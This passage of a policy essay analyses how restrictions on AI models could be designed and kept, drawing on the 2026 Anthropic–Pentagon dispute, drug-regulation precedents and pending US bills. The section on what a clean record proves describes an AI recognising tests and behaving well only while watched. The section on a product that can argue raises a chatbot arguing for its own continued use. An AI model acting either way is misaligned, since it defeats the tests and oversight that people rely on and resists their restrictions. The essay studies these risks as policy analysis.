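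Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this history from a later court opinion.

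On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department to name the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

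Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was containment, because the company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for them. It objected to surveillance on rights grounds, so better evidence of safety would not remove that objection.

Hegseth argued that an AI model with too many limits might stop working in the middle of a military operation. Thayer (2026) defended him in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer wrote that a company may refuse the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable for anyone who depends on a product, but the department could have addressed it by changing suppliers, without forbidding its contractors to have unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

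Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic also found it contradictory to call Claude a danger while demanding six more months of use. The two positions are compatible, because a gradual withdrawal can be safer than a sudden one, but the demand shows how much the department relied on Claude.

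Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under one law, the ban on use by federal agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings | The label under a 2018 law on secure purchasing |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
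| Main reason | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The department could reasonably see Claude as a security risk |
| Effect | Blocks the wider bans, but the department may stop buying Claude | The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim" in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Washington court had deferred more to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the label while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war.

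On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

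A company has more trouble keeping a restriction when the government is a customer, because the government can punish the company for it. Anthropic kept its limits, but a company with less money might have given in. The government is also a poor judge of restrictions when it is one of the users. In June the same administration had taken Fable offline over fears about foreign military intelligence, so it wanted fewer limits on its own use of Anthropic's models and more on other people's.

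Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges also backed Anthropic in court, although some may have objected to the punishment without supporting the limits.

### Whether a limit only moves the users

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. It had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the model was built into several systems, including a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. Anthropic's limits still apply to Claude, but they don't affect what the department does with other companies' models.

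Opponents of restrictions sometimes argue that limiting one company only moves its users to another. This argument is most convincing when rival products do the same job. Taking Fable offline probably stopped few attackers, because several other models could find the software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. The argument is less convincing for GPT-4o, whose users could have switched to another chatbot but often fought to keep the one they had.

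Even when users switch to another company, a limit can give people time to prepare. Anthropic's partners, for example, could repair a lot of software before rivals matched Mythos. The argument that users will switch is therefore stronger against a permanent limit on one company than against a temporary one.

A restriction on a single AI model is easier to keep when users can switch to another model, because they have less reason to fight it. It is also less useful, because switching lets them avoid it. Families who wanted eteplirsen had no approved alternative, so they put all their effort into changing the FDA's mind. A limit on every company's models would be much harder to avoid, but it would leave AI users without an alternative too, which would give them more reason to fight it.

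If AI companies all adopted the same limit, their users couldn't avoid it by moving to a rival. But an agreement between competitors to limit their products may break American antitrust law. Even the fear of a lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to one another about safety.

The FDA's rules bind all drug companies, so the companies do not need to agree among themselves on what to prove before selling a drug. Until AI has similar rules, antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to set up a shared restriction and keep it.

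### A product that can argue

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can talk to its users, so it could in principle argue for its own continued use. GPT-4o's defenders said they campaigned for the model because they were attached to it or needed it for work. Those reasons do not show that the model persuaded them to campaign.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that AI companies could use their own systems to turn public opinion against restrictions, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Drug companies already pay some of the patients and doctors who speak at FDA hearings, but an AI company could reach far more people at very little cost. Such campaigns could make restrictions harder to keep, though nobody has yet shown that they have.

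### What a clean record proves

Doctors kept records of patients who took natalizumab under tight restrictions, and learned from them who could take it safely. The records were useful because the drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring the patient. An AI that can tell when people are watching may behave well under close supervision and differently when it has more freedom.

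Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy model would misbehave in 5 per cent of tests. If the model passes 100 tests in a row, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls to about one in 1,500. But if an untrustworthy model could recognise every test and behave well in it, passing those 100 tests would leave the chance at one in ten. The numbers are invented, but they show that extra tests of the same kind may add no evidence.

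An AI product might itself change its behaviour once a restriction is lifted. With drugs, the change would be in the people who use or prescribe them. For example, doctors who reliably tested clozapine patients while the rules required it may be less careful now that the rules don't.

This gives a regulator a good reason to keep a restriction despite a clean record, but it also makes the restriction harder to defend in public. Each year without an accident strengthens the users' case, and the regulator has to explain why it does not trust results that look excellent. However, a regulator that can dismiss any good result as a performance may never lift a restriction, even on a model that is safe. The companies and their critics would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to lift it.

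### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether an agency like the FDA could control the most advanced AI models. Carpenter is the political scientist who modelled how the FDA weighs delay against error. The two describe *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They identify conditions that make this work for drugs, and doubt that AI yet meets them:

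| What approval needs | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that others can modify, which may change its risks |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor that files the application | A few large developers, but possibly many smaller firms that adapt or deploy models |
| Risks that tests can measure | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, in large groups of patients | Harms that nobody has imagined or can assign a probability to |
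| Visible testing and development | Registered trials that outside experts help to design | Patchy disclosure by developers |
| Enforcement | Help from doctors, insurers and other agencies | Laboratories in countries with weaker rules |

How a regulator defines the product matters. Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a regulator who approved only the model would not have decided who could use it for hacking.

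An unapproved AI model can also be more dangerous than an unapproved drug. A failed drug usually goes unused, whereas someone could steal a model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission for some kinds of training, before they have anything to release.

Even when developers are honest, tests can miss dangers that the testers haven't thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests to see how institutions would cope with bad conditions, but they did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. People who try to provoke dangerous behaviour from AI models can make the same mistake.

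The FDA does not always enforce its own rules well, either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that within five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator with less experience and fewer visible companies would probably struggle more.

Some features of the AI industry would help a regulator, though. Training an advanced model takes huge amounts of computing power, which the owners of data centres can observe. Drug companies have a reason to behave well towards the FDA because they will need its approval for later products. AI developers release new models often, so they should have the same incentive if each one needs approval.

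The poor fit makes AI restrictions harder to keep at present, but Carpenter and Ezell do not think it rules out an approval system. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to approve drugs in advance, and good tests took decades to develop. They hope that reporting rules and better evaluations could prepare the way for approval of AI systems. They acknowledge the main objection to learning slowly, that a severe enough accident could happen first and leave conditions that are hard to escape.

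### How dependence could remove the option of restraint

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to halt or slow AI development if they later decide they must. He lists 15 developments that could stop them from doing so, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody tracks them. Another is that the economy, the military and ordinary people come to depend on AI. Slowing or halting AI development would then cause large, immediate harm, and investors who had bet on further progress would also lose money.

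He rates this dependence as difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. These ratings are his judgements, not measurements. He expects the dependence and the influence to make each other worse, because companies gain influence as more people rely on their products, and they can use it to resist limits. He also notes that lost jobs and criminal uses of AI might turn the public against it even as more people use it.

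The Pentagon dispute gives some evidence both for and against the worry about dependence. Removing Claude was slow even though the department badly wanted to do it, but it finished within about seven months. It could do so because other companies' models were ready to replace Claude. A country that tried to give up AI altogether would have no replacement.

Barnett suggests that governments could make restraint less burdensome by stopping the training of more powerful models but letting people keep using existing ones. Amylyx did something similar when it withdrew Relyvrio but let current patients continue taking it, and few of them fought the decision. For AI, this would protect most of what users already have, though not the improvements they expect.

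The plan works only if the existing models are safe enough to leave running. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a drug company stops shipping a dangerous drug, patients will eventually run out, but people who have downloaded a dangerous model can keep using it and make more copies. Barnett points out that even if a developer deleted a model, the developer could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

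He therefore wants governments to prepare early, by tracking AI chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do, because nobody knows in advance when restraint will become impossible. These measures affect users little and can be undone. A ban based on the same uncertainty would be harder to defend, since opponents of the saccharin ban succeeded and later evidence supported them.

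## Designing restrictions for AI that is useful but not trusted

People who use a restricted AI model will usually want fewer limits on it, and sometimes they will be right. A good design loosens the limits when the evidence improves, not just when demand grows. Congress is already considering rules that would do part of this, mainly the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October 2026.

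### Permissions and suspensions that run out

A regulator could let a developer offer a model's riskiest abilities, such as finding flaws in software, for one year at a time. Three months before the year ended, the developer would submit new test results and its records of misuse. If the regulator did not renew permission, the developer would have to switch off those abilities, but the rest of the model would keep running.

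Translarna had a yearly permission like this, but the drug stayed on sale while each renewal was pending. An AI regulator could reduce that weakness by letting existing customers keep using a tool during a late review while barring the developer from adding new ones. The developer would then lose sales if the review ran long, but existing customers would not suddenly lose the tool because officials were slow.

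Renewal can become a formality, as it did when Congress kept extending its protection of saccharin. A yearly review may also come too late. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a developer might replace a model before its first renewal. The regulator could attach the permission to the ability rather than to the model, so that a new version keeps the old expiry date. Each customer's access could expire too, as each patient's does under TOUCH.

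The FRONTIER Act puts the time limit on the suspension instead, so a suspended model comes back if officials do nothing. If the Commerce Secretary suspends a model in an emergency, the first order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A time limit on a suspension protects users from a ban that continues after the reasons for it are gone, but it also lets officials who are short of staff, or tired of complaints, end the suspension by missing a deadline. The limit makes sense in an emergency, when one official has acted quickly on little evidence. For long-term access to dangerous abilities, it makes more sense for the permission to expire, because the developer has had time to collect evidence and should have to show it.

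### Conditions on paper before release

Before a release, the developer and the regulator could write down which findings would lead them to suspend the model and which tests it would have to pass to be restored. For a model like Fable, they might agree to suspend it if outside testers got a dangerous exploit past the filters in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and if weaker public models could not produce the same exploit. The model would return once new testers had made about 3,000 independent attempts to get past the repaired filters without a success, which is enough to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000.

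Amylyx kept a promise of this kind when Relyvrio failed its trial, whereas Anthropic and the government had no such agreement in June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Act is less specific about what would trigger a suspension. It defines the kind of danger but leaves the tests for it to methods that the Secretary may or may not publish.

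Written conditions don't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and a developer can tune a model to pass a known test. If a result is close to the passing threshold, the developer will also dispute the test, as Covis disputed Makena's trial. Officials therefore still need the power to suspend a model for a reason the conditions don't list. A short time limit on these suspensions would keep officials from using them to avoid the written conditions.

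### A second body that can refuse

A second body with its own budget and staff could refuse to widen access to a dangerous AI ability even when a regulator wanted to, much as Medicare restricted coverage of Aduhelm after the FDA approved it.

Giving each of two bodies a veto over loosening restrictions prevents some mistakes but causes others. Suppose, for illustration, that each body wrongly agrees to loosen a necessary restriction 20 per cent of the time, and wrongly refuses to loosen an unnecessary one 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, both will wrongly agree only 4 per cent of the time, but at least one will wrongly refuse 36 per cent of the time. That rate of wrongful refusal may be acceptable for abilities that could kill many people, but it is too high for ordinary chatbot features. The veto also prevents fewer mistakes if both bodies rely on the developer's tests,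 because they will tend to make the same ones.

Neither bill contains such a veto. OpenAI's plan for federal rules would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress removed after thalidomide.

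Both bills rely on private auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed auditor, who could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Licensing would reduce that danger, though developers would still hire their own auditors.

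### Known users, and wider access in steps

A developer can release a restricted model in stages, starting with people who have shown who they are and why they need it. Before each new group gets access, an outside reviewer would check how the previous group used the model. Records from the TOUCH prescribing program served a similar purpose for the drug natalizumab.

Knowing who the users are also makes a narrower suspension possible. Anthropic shut everyone out in June because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign, and Mythos came back before Fable because the government had a list of Mythos's users. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit a restriction to particular people or purposes, or to the time when certain safeguards are missing. That power is of little use if the developer can't tell its users apart.

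Identity checks fail if people can easily lie, as some teenagers apparently could on Character.AI. They also favour large organisations. Project Glasswing began with companies such as Apple and Google, but a self-employed security researcher may do equally good work without any staff to fill in the forms. Published criteria and a deadline for answering applications would help independent researchers. A check at the start also can't show what an honest applicant's employees will do a year later, so the developer would have to keep monitoring use.

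### A tested model to fall back on

When Fable's filters stop a request, an older model answers it. Developers could prepare for a full suspension in the same way, by keeping the previous model running with enough computing capacity for everyone who would have to switch.

The numbers in this example are invented. A popular model has three kinds of users, who lose money each day that it is offline:

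| Users | Number | Daily loss for each, no fallback | Daily loss for each, with older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 10 million | $1 | $0.20 |
| Businesses | 100,000 | $400 | $100 |
| Hospitals and utilities | 1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| All users together | | $70 million | $14 million |

An official suspends the model for 30 days while testers investigate a flaw. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals would otherwise use the flaw in that time to do $6 billion of damage, so the suspension prevents an expected $600 million. If users can switch to an older model, the suspension costs them $420 million, and she is right to keep it in place. Without the older model it would cost them $2.1 billion, more than the damage it is expected to prevent, and the people demanding an end to it would be right.

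The fallback also changes who has a reason to campaign. Suppose a campaign costs an organisation $100,000 and would end the suspension ten days early. Without a fallback, a hospital would save $200,000, so the campaign would be worth the money. With the older model as a fallback, it would save only $20,000. An ordinary business would save too little either way. Without a fallback, an official could therefore face campaigns from 1,000 respected and easily organised hospitals and utilities, while the people she had protected from an attack would not know it. With a fallback, she would face far fewer campaigns, though trade associations could still share the cost of one and the developer would still want its best product back.

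The older model is no help if it has the same flaw, so testers who found a flaw in the new model would have to check the older one for it immediately. The older model may also have other dangers, as GPT-4o did, and some users may reject it, as many of GPT-4o's users rejected GPT-5.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

A sudden switch can cause an accident in a hospital or a power station. A regulator could require such places to rehearse a shutdown before using a new model to run equipment or approve treatment. Until then, they could use it only for advice. On an agreed date, the developer would cut off the model for a day. The hospital would record what stopped working, how long staff took to switch to the older model or to paper, and whether the change put any patient at risk. Later it would repeat the test without warning staff.

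The drug cases don't directly test this idea, so the support for it comes from AI cases. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. When Fable went offline, a law firm advised companies to find every connection to it, which they could have done before they began to rely on it.

Managers may schedule the rehearsal for a quiet Sunday, when they would learn very little from it. Staff can lose the skills they need to work without the model, so the hospital would need to repeat even a successful rehearsal. The limit also has a real drawback, because intensive care units would have to wait until the hospital was ready before using a model that could already help.

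### A hearing for users

Users often know things about a restriction that its designers don't. AIDS patients knew why people were cheating in trials, and clozapine patients knew how a missed form could interrupt their treatment. A regulator could hold a public hearing within two weeks of imposing a restriction on AI and publish its answers to the main complaints within a month. It could then exempt particular users or improve the fallback. But complaints alone could not end the restriction, because that decision would depend on the written conditions and the evidence of safety.

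Speakers would have to disclose any payment from a developer. The FDA only recommends this disclosure at its own hearings. The regulator would also reserve time for people who do not use the model but could suffer from its misuse.

Testimony may still influence officials privately, as it may have done with eteplirsen. The hearing could also become a formality that changes nothing. Requiring written answers makes that harder, but the answers may still be poor.

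The FRONTIER Act gives only the developer a right to a hearing. Users would have to hope that the company's interests matched their own.

### Who has to prove what

A drug company must prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Both AI bills would let a developer release a model without permission, then make the government justify stopping it. They differ over when the government has to make its case, and to whom:

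| | Drug approval | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | Yes | No | No |
| Who must prove the case | The company, before sale | Commerce, after a suspension starts | Commerce, before a suspension starts |
| Who decides | FDA | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| When a court can step in | After the FDA's decision | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | Before any suspension |

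At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing. A judge who later reviews a final order can overturn it only if it is unlawful or unreasonable, and by then the developer bears most of the burden of proof.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told reporters that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that overrides some state laws, according to Stanciuc.

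The suspension of Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could impose and lift such an order before a court could examine the evidence for it, though he would have to give reasons and conditions for the models' return. He might also avoid the Act, which is the only route for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, by citing a different reason, such as the possible use by foreign military intelligence cited in Lutnick's letter. Under Anthropic's rule, a judge who saw only the evidence now public would probably have refused to suspend the models, and that would probably have been right.

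Anthropic's rule looks worse when a danger is serious but uncertain. The official in the invented example put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. That was enough to justify a suspension when there was a fallback, but a judge might not accept it as an imminent risk. The draft would also be slow if a flaw became public on a Friday night. It would be reasonable to let officials suspend a model for a week or two first, then require them to convince a judge if they want longer.

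Some harms would fall outside both bills. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report four kinds of serious incident, three of which need not have harmed anyone. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the government could act only on very large risks. The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single incident, so a chatbot that harmed its users one at a time, as the lawsuits allege GPT-4o did, would not qualify as such a risk however many people it harmed.

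Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill, which had a better chance of passing before 2027, according to Semafor.

### What delay costs

About 150,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better medicine might prevent. If AI could do the work of millions of skilled researchers, a cure for cancer that might otherwise take until 2200 could arrive within years. If a restriction delayed that cure, people would die as a result, though nobody could identify them.

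The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper in 2026 on when to launch an AI far more capable than people, judged by the interests of those now alive. In his simplest model, even a 96 per cent risk of catastrophe can be acceptable. Suppose success would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, so a 4 per cent chance of success is worth 56 years, more than the 40 or so that a typical person might otherwise expect.

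Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by allowing that people may care less about years in the distant future, and that safety research may make a later launch much less dangerous. These changes can favour waiting. He also accepts that other medical advances could justify a far longer wait, because more people would live through it, but he does not estimate how likely such advances are.

Most of the designs above would do little to slow medical research, because they limit only particular abilities and users. A cancer laboratory could be among the first users verified to use a model's restricted biology skills. New drugs would still need trials and factories, so delaying a model by a month would not necessarily delay a cure by as long.

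When a restriction delays useful AI, whether the delay is justified depends on the size of the danger. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 50,000 deaths a day, an invented and generous figure. A month's delay would then lead to 1.5 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 5,300. It would do far more harm than good if it only prevented an attack that might kill a few hundred people. And if nobody uses the month to test or repair the system, those 1.5 million people die without the system becoming any safer.

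### Large companies and slow approval

Critics of approval rules often point to delays in approving drugs. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that similar rules for AI would slow useful work across the economy and favour companies that can afford lawyers and long delays over start-ups and university laboratories that cannot. The essay also suggests that requiring approval for software that produces speech might violate the US Constitution.

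The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the worry about small companies. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. The Act's emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, the power will not cover them.

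The essay's argument about speed is harder to answer. It cites the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to reach the market, most of which goes on research and trials. The FDA's review takes about ten months, but even a review of that length would take up most of an AI model's useful life. Regulators would have to decide within weeks, which they could do only with enough skilled testers. Limiting the rules to a few dangerous abilities would reduce the work and probably the constitutional problem, though nobody can be sure how American courts would rule.

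### Mistakes that users notice first

A regulator that can ignore its critics can leave its mistakes uncorrected. If the FDA had been able to ignore the public in 1977, it would have gone ahead with its mistaken ban on saccharin. The public seldom blames officials for the benefits a restriction prevents, so officials who have little to fear from users may keep a restriction for too long.

Hearings with written answers and expiry dates on emergency orders would help. An independent auditor could also publish a yearly estimate of what users lose under each limit, so that the regulator could not assume they lose nothing. These measures still depend on someone being willing to act on the information.

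Legislators should therefore keep the power to overrule the regulator. Congress used that power fairly carefully on saccharin. Legislators could also use it to lift the limits on a popular but dangerous AI model, and no design can remove that risk without also making the regulator's mistakes permanent.
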